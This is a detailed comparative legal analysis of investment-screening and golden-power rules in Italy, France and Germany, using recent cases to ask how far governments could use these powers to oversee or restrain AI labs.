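Manta Aircraft, an Italian start-up, planned a joint venture in China with Shenyang Aviation Industry Group, a state-controlled company. The venture was to pay for developing and building two civil prototypes of a passenger aircraft. In October 2024 the Italian government vetoed the project on national security grounds.

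TAR Lazio rejected Manta's challenge in June 2025 (judgment 11160/2025). It said that the case concerned technology leaving Italy for a company under Chinese control, so the EU's rules on screening inward investment did not apply. It also said that Manta could not rely on the free movement of capital. Manta had complained that the law treats a start-up that is not yet operating like a large company. The court replied that the firm's size was irrelevant and that the test was whether the particular project could harm the state's essential interests.

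The Council of State confirmed the veto in March 2026 (judgment 2180/2026). According to *Principali novità in materia Golden Power e cenni sul quadro UE*, a briefing by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the government had acted on a highly precautionary basis, since the aircraft were civil. This is in some tension with Cedacri, but the two cases concern different stages. Manta had proposed a definite act, putting its technology into a foreign venture, and the government took a precautionary view of how dangerous that act was.

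For an AI lab, the closest parallel to the Manta case would be a joint venture that received the lab's code, weights or engineers outside the EU. A small lab with no product on the market could face a veto, as Manta did, and a civil purpose would not necessarily protect it.

TAR Lazio also considered whether the golden power is compatible with the Italian constitution. It held that the power does not take away a firm's economic freedom, because it only blocks single acts (*singoli atti*) that conflict with the state's higher interests and does not restrict business generally. Manta lost its Chinese partner and the partner's money, but the veto applied to the joint venture, not to the development of the aircraft itself. A lab ordered to stop all research could cite the court's reasoning against the government, since such an order would restrict its whole business.

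## Italy: what the government can order and how it enforces it

Once a firm or a buyer has filed, the Italian government has 45 days to decide, and if it does nothing the transaction can proceed.

### From the filing to the decree

Filings go to the prime minister's office, where an interministerial coordination group (*Gruppo di coordinamento*) examines them. The group includes ten ministries and the prime minister's military and diplomatic advisers. The national cybersecurity agency takes part when a case concerns its field. For each filing, the group picks one ministry to lead the inquiry and propose an outcome. In 2025 the enterprise ministry led 335 cases, the economy ministry 175, the health ministry 132 and the defence ministry 114.

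Under Decree-Law 21 of 2012, the 45 days start when the filing is complete. The clock stops once if the group asks the parties for information, which they must supply within ten days, and once if it questions third parties, who have twenty. Later questions do not stop it. If everyone answers on time, a review lasts at most 75 days. It can last longer when a foreign investment goes through the EU cooperation mechanism, because the clock also stops if another member state or the European Commission announces that it will comment. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri counted 24 such announcements among the 87 investments that Italy sent to the mechanism in 2025. According to ADVANT Nctm, Law 4 of 2026 also prevents the government from concluding its review of a deal in finance until the Commission and the European Central Bank have finished any reviews of their own.

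During the review, a notified company decision has no effect and a buyer cannot vote its new shares. Firm A, the Italian-owned lab in Milan, could therefore face a short pause. If it filed a resolution to turn its research data centre into a commercial hosting business, it would have to wait for an answer before carrying out the resolution, but its other work could continue.

The group clears a transaction itself if its members unanimously see no reason to act and the parties raise no objection. It did so 404 times in 2025. Only the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet, can attach conditions or impose a veto. The lead ministry sends it a reasoned proposal, and the order takes the form of a prime ministerial decree. Sweden keeps the decision further from politicians, with agencies analysing cases and determining what breaches the national rules, according to a Swedish official's account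 in Il Foglio. An Italian cabinet that wanted to act against an AI lab would not have to persuade an independent agency first.

If a firm fails to file, the prime minister's office can open a review on its own initiative. It must first establish that the firm had a duty to file, and the 45 days start when that inquiry ends. Officials who learned that a lab was training a dangerous model would have to identify a notifiable decision before the cabinet could order anything.

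### Monitoring and penalties

Decrees that attach conditions normally name who will check compliance. An interministerial committee does this for 5G plans, and one or two ministries do it in most other cases. Firms usually have to submit compliance reports, often once or twice a year. The government can also use the Guardia di Finanza, the financial police, which has the power to inspect and investigate.

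The government's yearly report to parliament gives the reasons for each order but seldom the conditions, and the government's files are not public. In January 2025 the Council of State upheld the government's refusal to show a regional councillor its documents on the sale of a hospital in Molise, a deal in which the government had chosen not to use its powers. If the cabinet put limits on an AI lab, independent researchers probably could not find out what the limits were, let alone whether the lab complied.

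Under the decree-law, a decision carried out in breach of the filing or standstill rules, or against a veto, is void. The government can order the firm and its counterparty to restore the earlier situation at their own expense. An investor that breaks its conditions loses its votes for as long as the breach lasts. The government can also impose a fine within these limits:

- the minimum is 1 per cent of the combined turnover of the firms involved in their last financial year;
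- the maximum is twice the value of the transaction.

If a US company with a turnover of €2 billion bought Firm A, which has a turnover of €40 million, for €300 million without filing, the fine would be between €20.4 million and €600 million. If Firm A instead changed the use of its data centre without filing, there might be no other firm involved, and the minimum would then fall to €400,000. There would also be no purchase price, so it is unclear how officials would work out the maximum.

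A well-funded lab could pay €400,000 and carry on. The power to void the decision and reverse its effects would be a greater threat. That power works well on a sale or a contract, which a government can treat as never having happened. But training produces a model, and it is an open question whether an order to restore the earlier situation could require the lab to delete the weights.

### What the government did in 2025

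In 2025 there were 903 filings and 178 pre-filings, the first time the yearly total exceeded 1,000. There were only 83 filings in 2019. Almost half of the 2025 filings turned out not to be covered by the law.

| Outcome of filings made in 2025 | Defence and national security (article 1) | 5G (article 1-bis) | Other sectors, including AI (article 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the law | 25 | 5 | 413 | 443 |
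| Cleared | 112 | 6 | 292 | 410 |
| Conditions | 14 | 15 | 15 | 44 |
| Veto | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Withdrawn or sent back for refiling | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The government used its powers 46 times. Among filings that fell within the law, it intervened in about 12 per cent of those under the defence article and 5 per cent of those under article 2. A lab with military customers is therefore more likely to face intervention than one without, and it cannot avoid the defence article by filing under article 2. A German-controlled buyer filed its purchase of Delo Instruments, a supplier of network testing equipment, under article 2, but the coordination group moved the case to the defence article because Delo had military and public customers. The government then attached conditions to the purchase.

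Both vetoes blocked purchases by non-EU investors. In August 2025 the government vetoed a deal that would have given the US company Nuburu 70 per cent of Tekne, which makes military vehicles and electronic systems. A Luxembourg company set up by the US firm Trumar Capital was to buy the shares, and Nuburu was then to buy the Luxembourg company. The government concluded that attaching conditions to the deal would not protect supplies to the armed forces.

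In December it opposed the sale of 45 per cent of Exsemicon, which makes electronic circuit boards, to XINGR Holdings of Singapore. According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, the know-how involved called for "maximum precaution", and conditions would have been hard to monitor. The same reasoning could apply to an AI lab. Officials would struggle to check from outside how the lab was using its chips or who had copied its weights, so a cabinet might prefer to veto an investment rather than set conditions. But the lab could keep training without the investor after a veto, whereas conditions would give officials at least some control over what it did.

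### Orders about data and computing

AI made up 3.5 per cent of the 2025 filings that fell within the law's scope, but neither AI nor cloud services appears as the strategic asset at stake in any published description of that year's orders. The closest cases concern a supercomputer, customer data, vehicles and digital security.

**Leonardo.** The supercomputer Leonardo, part of the EU's shared network of high-performance computers, serves research in fields from astrophysics to personalised medicine. An Italian company in the French technology group Atos operates it, and another Atos subsidiary holds intellectual property in the system. When the French company Météore Holding agreed to buy several Atos companies, including the Italian operator, the coordination group put the health ministry in charge and questioned Cineca, the university computing consortium in Bologna. Buyers from inside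 the EU must file for deals in health but not in AI, which may explain the choice of ministry and the emphasis on medical research. In January 2026 the government attached conditions to preserve Leonardo's work and research programmes, protect its know-how and avoid future dependence on foreign technology.

This was the closest the government came to regulating compute in 2025, and its aim was to keep the machine running. It also shows that the government can review a purchase of computing capacity because of how researchers use it, even when the buyer is European.

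The Chinese online retailer JD.com, registered in the Cayman Islands, bid through a German subsidiary for at least 31.74 per cent of Ceconomy, the German owner of a chain of electronics shops. Ceconomy's three Italian subsidiaries hold data used to profile shoppers. In November 2025 the Italian government imposed conditions on those subsidiaries because it was concerned that EU data protection guarantees would not apply outside the EU. Buying a foreign parent can therefore lead to duties for its Italian companies. If Firm C were in Milan and another foreign company bought its US parent, the Italian government could likewise impose conditions on Firm C, provided that its work was strategic.

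**Changan.** A Hong Kong company notified the government that it was setting up an Italian subsidiary, Changan Automobili Italia. Although the company was not acquiring an Italian firm, the government found that the project involved strategic assets in data processing and sensitive information, and it attached conditions in February 2026. Italy can thus review a foreign company's new business when it is founded. A US developer opening a Milan laboratory might have to accept conditions before hiring anyone, whereas it could open the same laboratory in Germany without a review.

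In October 2025 the Italian government attached conditions to a bid by Tata Motors, an Indian group, for the truck maker Iveco, which also processes and stores data and runs research centres in Italy. It did so even though Iveco had already separated out its defence business, which went to the Italian defence company Leonardo (unrelated to the supercomputer). The government wanted to protect the quality of Iveco's products and research projects, on which Italy's and Europe's future independence in these technologies might depend.

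**Tinexta.** Advent International, a US private equity firm, sought 38.74 per cent of Tinexta, which sells cybersecurity software and consulting, as the first step towards a full takeover. In December 2025 the government attached conditions to protect Tinexta's technology and its contracts with public bodies. Tinexta's defence subsidiary had to go into a trust, which would sell it to a buyer that the government approved. ADVANT Nctm describe this as the first significant step in Italy towards structural remedies, meaning orders to sell part of a business instead of rules on how to run it. A comparable condition might require an AI company to sell its military models team, which would probably continue the same work under a new owner.

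In 2025 Leonardo, the defence company, notified the government of a licence that is more relevant to model weights than any of these purchases. Leonardo wanted to license intellectual property in a security module for PRS, the encrypted service of Europe's satellite navigation system, to the European Union and the European Space Agency. The government attached conditions in December, even though the recipients were European public bodies. A lab could therefore face conditions under the defence article for licensing its weights, even if it sold no shares.

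### Conditions that keep firms working

Outside the 5G sector, the conditions imposed on 2025 filings break down as follows:

| Purpose of the condition | Share |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | 19% |
| Protection of know-how and technology | 19% |
| Continuity of activity | 19% |
| Regular reporting | 16% |
| Protection of research and development | 9% |
| Organisation and governance | 6% |
| Protection of sensitive information | 6% |
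| Reporting of particular events | 6% |

Conditions on supply, continuity and research make up 47 per cent of the total, and they generally oblige a firm to keep working. Know-how conditions often have a similar effect, because a typical one requires the firm to keep its technology in Italy. In May 2025 the government allowed a Singapore company to buy an Italian maker of blood filters on conditions meant to prevent a break in production. In December it also attached conditions when it allowed the takeover of EuroGroup Laminations, which makes parts for electric motors, because production and research might otherwise move outside the EU.

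The inquiry tends to produce conditions of this sort. The coordination group regularly questions the target's customers and trade associations, who can explain how much they depend on its products and have little reason to argue that it should produce less. Many conditions also begin as commitments that the parties offer during the review, and a buyer will more readily promise to maintain a research budget than to cut one. Even when an order harms a firm, public policy tends to keep it in business, since a 2022 decree-law gives firms subject to golden power orders access to certain support measures in specific circumstances.

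The government has ordered a firm to stop an activity at least once. It required UniCredit, as a condition of its bid for Banco BPM, to end its business in Russia within nine months. None of the published descriptions for 2025 includes an order to stop research.

### Pirelli: conditions on a shareholder

The government can change how a company is run even when a foreign investor already has a large stake in it, as it did with the tyre maker Pirelli. After Pirelli's Chinese shareholder ChemChina merged with Sinochem, the government used the golden power in June 2023 to limit the merged group's influence. The decree strengthened the position of Pirelli's chief executive, whom the Italian shareholder Camfin nominated. According to ADVANT Nctm, the decree effectively excluded Sinochem from strategic decisions.

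Sinochem kept its shares, however, and when its agreement with the other main shareholders came up for renewal in 2026, the government imposed stricter limits. Under the decree of 9 April 2026, Sinochem, which owns 34 per cent of the company, may propose at most three directors. Two of them must be independent, and none may hold a top post. The decree also prohibits the sharing of sensitive company information, requires Pirelli's management and administrative computer systems to remain autonomous, and bars Sinochem from interfering in strategic business. These limits last as long as Sinochem holds more than 9.99 per cent.

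The 2026 decree has no fixed end date, but Sinochem can escape it by selling most of its stake. The government reduced Sinochem, a 34 per cent shareholder, to a minor role on the board without buying any shares or forcing a sale.

A government could remove a foreign investor's influence over an AI lab in the same way, which might slow the lab down if the investor was pressing for faster development. But Pirelli's conditions concern who makes decisions and who sees information, and Pirelli remains free to develop the tyre sensors that made it strategic. In a lab under similar conditions, the remaining directors could still vote for a larger training run.

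### TIM: eight years of conditions

In TIM's case, the government imposed conditions without a filing. After finding in September 2017 that TIM and Vivendi had failed to report Vivendi's growing control, it issued a decree under the defence article in October and another under article 2 in November. The October decree also covered the TIM subsidiaries Sparkle, which runs international cables, and Telsy, which makes secure communications equipment.

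The October conditions dealt mainly with governance. The companies had to put an Italian board member with security clearance in charge of security matters and create a security unit with a role in decisions on strategic assets. The November conditions required TIM to plan and fund enough investment to keep its network working. A monitoring committee at the prime minister's office checked compliance.

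The conditions outlasted the situation that had led to them. In May 2018 Vivendi lost its majority on TIM's board to candidates put forward by the US fund Elliott. In July the government refused a request to withdraw the decrees, and in May 2025 the Council of State advised rejecting TIM's challenges to them. The government used its August 2025 decree on TIM's sale of Sparkle partly to tidy up the October 2017 conditions. A committee that the government set up in January 2024 monitors the new conditions. Its members come from the economy, defence, interior and enterprise ministries, the cybersecurity agency and the prime minister's office.

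The fine has taken longer. The government set it at €74.3 million in May 2018, and TIM must maintain a guarantee for that amount until the Council of State decides its appeal. In its 2025 judgment, TAR Lazio explained that a finding that a company failed to file is the basis for both the fine and the special powers, and that the government may handle them in separate proceedings. The government can therefore impose conditions within weeks, as it did on TIM, and leave the fine for later.

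TIM is a better model than Pirelli for supervising an AI lab, because the government's conditions applied to the company itself. A lab under comparable conditions would have a government-vetted director and a security unit involved in decisions about its most sensitive assets, so officials could learn of a large training run before it began. But the government could impose these conditions only because control of TIM had changed. Firm A has had the same Italian owners throughout, so the government has had no such grounds to impose conditions on it.

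### Deals that never happen

Investors also react to the risk of an order. The Bank of Italy estimated in a June 2026 study, quoted by Il Foglio, that about 350 mergers and acquisitions were lost. That is between two and three for every deal that the government blocked or restricted.

The fall appeared only in sectors where the government had used its powers, so a duty to notify AI deals is unlikely to deter many investors by itself, especially if the published orders still do not mention AI. A well-publicised veto on an AI company might deter them, but perhaps only temporarily. The Bank of Italy economists attributed the later recovery partly to clearer limits and more settled practice, and investors in AI would presumably adjust too.

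The economists also note that the affected sectors were among the most productive and technologically advanced in the economy, and conclude that the golden power temporarily held back their reorganisation. But they measured mergers and acquisitions, not the sales of small stakes that fund much AI research.

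## France: approval of foreign investors and the conditions attached to it

France's economy minister reviews only investments by foreigners and has no equivalent of Italy's power over company resolutions. French law treats the review of foreign investment as an exception to a general freedom to invest. Article L. 151-3 of the Monetary and Financial Code requires foreign investors to obtain the minister's approval before they invest in sensitive activities. Articles R. 151-1 onwards, issued by government decree, set out the details.

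According to the Direction générale du Trésor's *Lignes directrices relatives au contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (2025), the French Treasury's guide to the rules, an investment needs approval only if it meets all of these criteria:

- the investor is foreign;
- the target is an entity governed by French law;
- the target carries on an activity that contributes to the exercise of public authority or could harm public order, public security or national defence.

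None of this applies to a French-owned lab with no foreign investor. If Firm A were in Paris instead of Milan, the minister could not review its training plans, a change in its corporate purpose or its merger with another French company. Its owners could sell the whole firm without the minister's approval if the buyer was French and not under foreign control.

### Who counts as foreign

The definition of a foreign investor includes some buyers who seem French. It covers anyone without French nationality, French citizens whose tax residence is abroad, any organisation governed by foreign law, and any French company controlled by one of these. A dual national with French citizenship counts as French unless their tax residence is abroad.

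Every member of a chain of control counts as an investor, so one foreign link makes the investment foreign even if a French person is at the top. According to the Direction générale du Trésor, for example, a French holding company controlled by a Luxembourg fund is a foreign investor even if a French firm manages the fund. A lab that raises money only from Paris venture capitalists may therefore still have foreign investors under the law.

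Officials apply the test on the day of the transaction. If a French founder takes control of a lab while living in Lyon and moves to London a year later, the move does not lead to a review unless the founder moved to get around the rules.

### Which investments need approval

In France, the events that trigger the approval requirement depend on where the investor comes from (Goubeaux, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *France Tightens FDI Control for French Companies Listed Outside the EU*).

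| Investment | Investor from the EU or European Economic Area | Investor from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control of a French company | Approval | Approval |
| Buying all or part of a branch of its business | Approval | Approval |
| Passing 25% of the votes | Nothing to file | Approval |
| Passing 10% of the votes in a company listed on a regulated market | Nothing to file | Notification, after which the minister may require a full application |

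Control includes joint control and de facto control, where a shareholder without a majority decides the outcome of shareholders' meetings in practice. A German company that bought 40 per cent of a Paris lab might therefore need approval if the other shareholders were small and scattered, but not if the founders still held the majority and did not share control with the buyer.

The French government's *Décret n° 2023-1293 du 28 décembre 2023* (2023) extended the rules to cover acquiring control of a foreign company's French branch. If a US developer ran its Paris laboratory as a branch instead of a French subsidiary, a foreign buyer of that branch could still need approval.

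Since 17 August 2026, the 10 per cent rule has also covered French companies listed on the main exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Hong Kong. Before then, it applied only to those listed on regulated markets in the European Economic Area. If a French lab listed on Nasdaq, a US fund would now have to notify the minister on reaching 10 per cent of the votes, rather than 25. According to Jones Day's *France Expands 10% FDI Threshold to Foreign Listings* (2026), the count includes votes that investors hold in concert and instruments that may give access to shares.

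Some ways of acquiring a lab's technology fit none of these categories well. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired many of its employees without buying the company. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?* values the agreement at $17 billion. If a US developer did the same with Firm B, the Paris lab, it would gain no control or voting rights. The minister would have to argue that the engineers and the licence together were part of a branch of the business. That argument is plausible if most of a research team moves, but weak if the developer only licenses a model.

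Intra-group transactions usually don't need approval. Under French Business Law's *Article R151-7*, they are exempt if the same shareholder owns more than half of the capital or votes of the companies on both sides. The exemption does not apply when the purpose is to move all or part of a sensitive activity abroad. If Firm C, the German subsidiary of a US developer, were in Paris, the minister could therefore review the transfer of its research unit to California, as long as the unit's work was sensitive.

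The sale of a lab's compute supplier may also escape review. *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, the law firm Gide's review of 2025, reports the Treasury's view that data centres should in principle fall outside the rules if they offer only space for customers to install their own machines (simple colocation). McDermott's *French FDI review 2025* mentions an exception for sites whose customers raise particular national security concerns.

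### The review

The investor applies to the Treasury and may not complete the deal until the minister approves it. In the first phase, the minister has 30 business days from receiving a complete application to decide whether the investment falls outside the rules, can go ahead without conditions or needs further examination. In the second phase, the minister has up to 45 more business days to set conditions or refuse. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment In France*, the ministry almost always uses all 45 days. A case that needs further examination therefore takes about 15 weeks, plus any time the investor needs to complete the application.

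If the French minister does not answer an application in time, the law treats it as refused, whereas the Italian cabinet has to act before its deadline to stop a purchase. An investor could challenge either kind of refusal in court.

Investors that pass 10 per cent of the votes in a listed company use a quicker procedure. They notify the minister, who has 10 business days to decide whether to require a full application.

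A lab that is unsure whether its work is sensitive can ask the Treasury for a preliminary ruling. This would suit a lab with a general-purpose model, whose link to a sensitive activity is often unclear. Future investors would then know from the ruling whether they need approval. The Treasury wants applicants to describe a target's activities product by product and service by service, and to say at the start whether the target does any research and development. An investment fund need not name its subscribers at first, but officials may ask for the names later.

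If Firm B's sale to the US fund needed approval, Firm B might wait about 15 weeks for the money, but it could keep training its models in the meantime.

### Grounds for refusal

Under the rule in French Business Law's *Article R151-10*, the minister must first consider whether conditions alone would be enough to protect national interests. If not, the minister refuses the investment and must give reasons. The minister may consider the investor's links with a foreign government or public body.

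The minister may also refuse approval because of the investor's own record. One ground is a serious presumption that the investor is likely to commit one of a long list of offences, including fraud, money laundering, corruption and terrorism. Another is that the investor has breached the enforcement rules in the previous five years.

These grounds concern the investor and the effects of its investment, so a minister who thought Firm B's next model would be dangerous would have to explain how the US fund's stake made the danger worse. This would be easier if the fund wanted access to the weights or planned to move the research abroad. If Firm B intended to build the same model anyway, the minister would find it hard to show that refusing the fund protected anyone.

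### Conditions and their revision

The minister may attach conditions to an approval to ensure that "the planned investment does not undermine the national interests", as French Business Law's *Article L151-3* translates the provision. Typical conditions resemble the Italian ones. Theatrum Belli's *Contrôle des Investissements Étrangers en France*, a summary of the Treasury's report on 2024, lists keeping activities in France and protecting know-how and patents among their aims. Skadden's *French Authorities Release 2025 Annual Report and Update Guidelines on FDI Rules* (2025) quotes an example from the same report of a condition meant to keep a defence activity in France and prevent foreign regulations from restricting it. US export controls are one example, since they can apply to a technology once an American group owns it and limit whom the group may supply.

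Approval of a foreign investment in an AI lab is likely to come with conditions. In 2024 the minister attached them to 61 per cent of approvals involving research and development on critical technologies, the category that includes AI, compared with 54 per cent of all approvals.

Conditions can also give the state a say in a company's decisions. In early 2026 the minister approved the purchase of LMB Aerospace. According to Rimon's *M&A and Foreign Investment Control*, the state received a golden share that lets it block certain strategic decisions and guarantees it a presence in the company's governing bodies. The parties also committed to keeping activities in France, including LMB's site in Corrèze, in the centre of the country.

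The investor must notify the ministry within two months of the deal closing and then report yearly on its compliance. French officials can therefore learn a good deal about a lab that has accepted conditions.

The code allows conditions to be revised and leaves the details to decree. The Direction générale du Trésor's guidelines deal mainly with revisions requested by the investor, for example because the business or its ownership has changed. The 2023 decree simplified the procedure. A minister who became more worried about a lab's models two years after approving an investment might not be able to tighten the terms. It would be safer to include a review date in the original conditions, or to word them so that they become stricter as the models become more capable.

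### Orders against investors that break the rules

The minister's strongest powers apply after an investor has invested without approval or broken the conditions of approval. French Business Law's *Article L151-3-1 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* contains the article's text with an English translation.

If the investor never obtained approval, the minister must order it to do one or more of the following:

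- apply for approval;
- restore the earlier situation at its own expense;
- modify the investment.

If an investor breaks the conditions of its approval, the minister can withdraw the approval, set a deadline for compliance or impose substitute duties, which can include selling all or part of the sensitive business. Under French Business Law's *Article R151-13*, the minister can order the transfer of shares or of a branch of the business to an entity separate from the investor. The minister can back these orders with penalties that accrue daily.

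In either situation, if national interests are at risk, the minister can also take precautionary measures:

- suspend the voting rights on the shares that the investor should have had approval to hold;
- prohibit or limit dividends on those shares;
- temporarily suspend, restrict or prohibit the free disposal of assets linked to the sensitive activity;
- appoint a representative inside the company, at the company's expense, who can block any decision of its governing bodies that could harm national interests.

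The investor normally has 15 days to comment before the minister acts. The minister can skip this step in an emergency, in exceptional circumstances or if there is an imminent threat to public order, public security or national defence.

The minister's power over assets concerns their "free disposal" (*libre disposition*). In French property law, disposing of something usually means selling it, giving it away, pledging it or destroying it, and using it is a separate right. On that reading, the minister could stop a lab from selling its weights or sending them to its US shareholder, but the lab could still run the model and use its chips to train the next one.

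The representative comes closer to being able to halt AI development. If Firm B's board voted to pay for a larger training run, the representative could block the vote on the ground that the model would threaten public security. No other French screening power gives the state such direct control over a lab's decisions. But the veto covers only decisions of the governing bodies, and engineers can start many experiments under a budget that the board approved months earlier. The veto also depends on the investor's misconduct, so the US fund could argue that the reason for the measure had disappeared once it sold its shares or corrected the breach. If that argument succeeded, Firm B could hold the vote again.

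### The state's special share

France also has a form of golden share, the special share (*action spécifique*), under ordinance 2014-948. The government creates one by decree when it considers this necessary to protect the country's essential interests. The share can give the state the right to approve large shareholdings, send a non-voting representative to board meetings and oppose sales or pledges of important assets.

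The government may create a special share only in certain companies. In a 2026 guide, the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and is also the highest administrative court, explains that the device was at first reserved for companies that the state was privatising. A 2019 law on business, known as the PACTE law, extended it to companies that carry on an activity covered by investment screening and met one of these tests on 1 January 2018:

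- the company belonged to the portfolio of the state's shareholding agency;
- the company was listed on a stock exchange, and the public investment bank Bpifrance held at least 5 per cent of it, directly or indirectly.

The 2018 date excludes new AI companies from the extension. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, was founded in 2023, so it could not have met either test. An older industrial group in which the state already held shares might qualify if it built models itself. For a newer lab, the government would have to negotiate a share, as it did with LMB Aerospace, and could do so only if a foreign investor sought approval. Even then, the usual rights would let the state oppose the sale of a lab's weights but not the lab's decision to train a model.

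### Filings, conditions and refusals

The Treasury received 418 filings in 2025, up from 128 in 2014, according to its report published on 24 September 2026. Of the 2025 filings, 384 were applications for approval, 30 were requests for a preliminary ruling and 4 used the quick procedure for listed companies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 309 | 392 | 418 |
| Investments within the rules | 135 | 182 | 167 |
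| Share approved with conditions | 44% | 54% | 49% |

Research and development on critical technologies accounted for 11 per cent of approvals in 2025, or about 18 investments, down from 14 per cent in 2024. Investors from outside the European Economic Area made up 67 per cent of the total, and financial investors such as private equity firms took part in half of the transactions.

France attaches conditions far more often than its neighbours. Italy used its powers in about 10 per cent of the 2025 filings that fell within its law, and the EU-wide share is similar. The comparison with Italy is rough because its figures also include company resolutions and intra-group transactions, many of them routine.

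Refusals are rare. Mondaq's *Between Openness And Sovereignty* reports that the Treasury counted seven in four years, while the minister approved 484 investments in 2023, 2024 and 2025 alone. The Treasury acknowledges that some investors withdrew their applications before the minister could refuse them, or because they expected conditions that would be hard to accept. The review therefore stopped more than seven deals, but nobody has published the total.

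### Photonis and Segault

The ministry seldom publishes its refusals, but the parties have disclosed some of the best-known ones. Photonis makes the light-amplifying tubes in night-vision equipment and supplies the French armed forces. In 2020 the US company Teledyne tried to buy it from the French investment firm Ardian. The government discussed conditions with Teledyne for months, then refused the purchase in December because it wanted the technology to stay under French control. HLD, another French investor, bought Photonis in 2021.

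In 2023 the US group Flowserve agreed to buy Velan, a Canadian valve manufacturer that owned Segault and another French subsidiary. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes the two subsidiaries as makers of valves for France's nuclear submarines and reactors. The minister refused to let Flowserve acquire them, amid concern that US export rules could then restrict parts the navy relied on. The refusal ended the whole takeover, including the part in Canada.

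In these cases, the minister wanted the companies to keep supplying France. Both kept operating under other owners, and an AI lab in their position would be expected to do the same.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The largest recent sale of an AI company with French roots is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which the companies announced on 3 September 2026. They expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approvals. Cherney, Dastin and Godoy report in *Le ministère américain de la Justice enquête sur le rachat* that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an essential distribution channel for AI. No French review has been reported so far, but the French ministry seldom announces its reviews.

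France would have only a partial claim to review the deal. Three French founders set up Hugging Face in 2016, but it moved its head office to the United States in 2017. Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* points out that it is not legally a French company. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Nvidia et Hugging Face*, the founders hold less than 40 per cent of the capital, and no French fund is a shareholder.

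The Segault case suggests that the minister could still become involved if Hugging Face has a French subsidiary that does sensitive work. Nvidia would acquire control of the subsidiary indirectly and would need approval for that part of the purchase. The need for approval would depend largely on whether the subsidiary's research was linked to defence, energy or another sensitive activity. Hosting other people's models may not count as research. A refusal might lead Nvidia to give up the purchase or leave the French business out of it. In either case, Hugging Face's platform, which hosts about three million models, could stay online.

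### Proposals to widen the rules

In their May 2025 evaluation for the National Assembly, *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France*, the deputies Jolivet and de Lépinau (2025) proposed adding AI, data centres and digital platforms to the covered sectors. If AI became a sector in its own right, officials would no longer have to show that a lab's research was linked to a sensitive activity. The deputies also proposed a power to intervene after a deal has closed, on the British model. The EU's new regulation requires France to have a version of that power by January 2028 in any case.

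Members of parliament have since introduced two bills. In March 2026 Philippe Juvin, a conservative, proposed extending screening to nuclear energy, the media and sensitive data, and writing the conditions for approval into statute. In September Aurélie Trouvé and Mathilde Panot, of the radical left, proposed covering any activity whose disappearance would make France dependent on foreigners or destabilise local employment. Both bills would have the minister review more foreign investments. As Mondaq describes them, neither would let the minister review a lab that has no foreign investor, and the September bill would give the minister more reason to keep labs operating.

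## Germany: acquisition reviews and orders restricting foreign trade

The German economics ministry reviews company acquisitions under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act of 2013 and an ordinance that sets out the details. A less discussed power in the act lets the ministry restrict a particular dealing with a foreign country even when nobody is buying a company.

### Two kinds of acquisition review

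The ordinance provides for a cross-sector review and a defence-specific review, according to the ministry's translation in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*. The act, translated in Respectus' *Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG) v. 6. Juni 2013*, specifies who must agree to a prohibition.

| | Cross-sector review | Defence-specific review |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | From outside the EU and EFTA | Any foreign buyer, including one from the EU |
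| German companies | All | Makers of military goods, holders of secret defence patents, makers of security products for classified material, sites vital to defence |
| Smallest stake | 10, 20 or 25% of votes, depending on the activity | 10% of votes |
| Filing | Compulsory for 27 listed activities, including some AI | Always compulsory |
| Interest protected | Public order or security in Germany or another member state, and certain EU programmes | Germany's essential security interests |
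| Who must agree to a prohibition | The federal government as a whole | The foreign, interior and defence ministries |

A lab would come under the defence-specific review if it wrote software specially for military use, because the German list of military goods includes such software. A French company buying 10 per cent of that lab would have to file. Dropping the military work would not necessarily take the lab out of this review, since the ordinance also covers companies that used to make such goods and still have the know-how. Other labs come under the cross-sector review, and whether their investors must file depends mainly on the narrow AI entry in the list for that review.

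An investor whose voting share is below the threshold can still come under review if the deal gives it extra board seats, a veto over strategic decisions or access to sensitive information, and if its influence then matches that of an investor at the threshold. The parties need not file such a deal, so the ministry has to find out about it some other way. The ordinance also adds together the votes of state-controlled investors from the same non-EU country. Two sovereign wealth funds from one Gulf state, each with 10 per cent of a listed AI company, would together reach the 20 per cent threshold.

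The review also covers the purchase of a separable part of a business, or of all the equipment it needs to operate. A US developer that took over a Berlin lab's research division could face a review even if it bought no shares.

Germany exempts intra-group transactions from review only if the same company wholly owns the businesses on both sides and all the contracting parties have their headquarters in the same non-EU country. If the US parent of Firm C, the German research subsidiary, moved its shares in Firm C to another of its US companies, the exemption would apply. If the parent bought the research division from Firm C itself, the seller would have its headquarters in Germany, so on the wording of the ordinance the ministry could review the purchase. Reviewing such purchases is probably the easiest way for Germany to prevent an existing foreign owner from moving AI research out of the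 country, but the parent could still continue the research in Germany.

### Filing, standstill and deadlines

When filing is compulsory, the buyer must do it without delay after signing the contract. The purchase has no legal effect until the ministry clears it or lets its deadline pass. Until then, the buyer may not exercise voting rights, and the company may not give the buyer information about the parts of the business that led to the review. For an AI lab, that information would presumably include model weights and training code. People who break these rules risk up to five years in prison.

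Parties that do not have to file may complete the deal at once, but a later prohibition would undo it. They can remove this risk by applying for a certificate of non-objection, which they receive automatically if the ministry does not open a review within two months.

The act sets these time limits:

- The ministry has two months to open a review after it learns of the contract, and a filing counts as learning of it.
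- It cannot open a review more than five years after the parties signed.
- Once it has all the documents, it has four months to decide.
- It can add three months in difficult cases, and one more if the deal particularly affects defence.

The review period pauses while the ministry waits for further information or negotiates terms with the parties. According to Dechert, the ministry readily uses these pauses to gain time, and reviews can last much longer than the statutory deadlines suggest. Simple cases go faster, and the ministry cleared about 41 per cent of the 2025 filings within 30 days.

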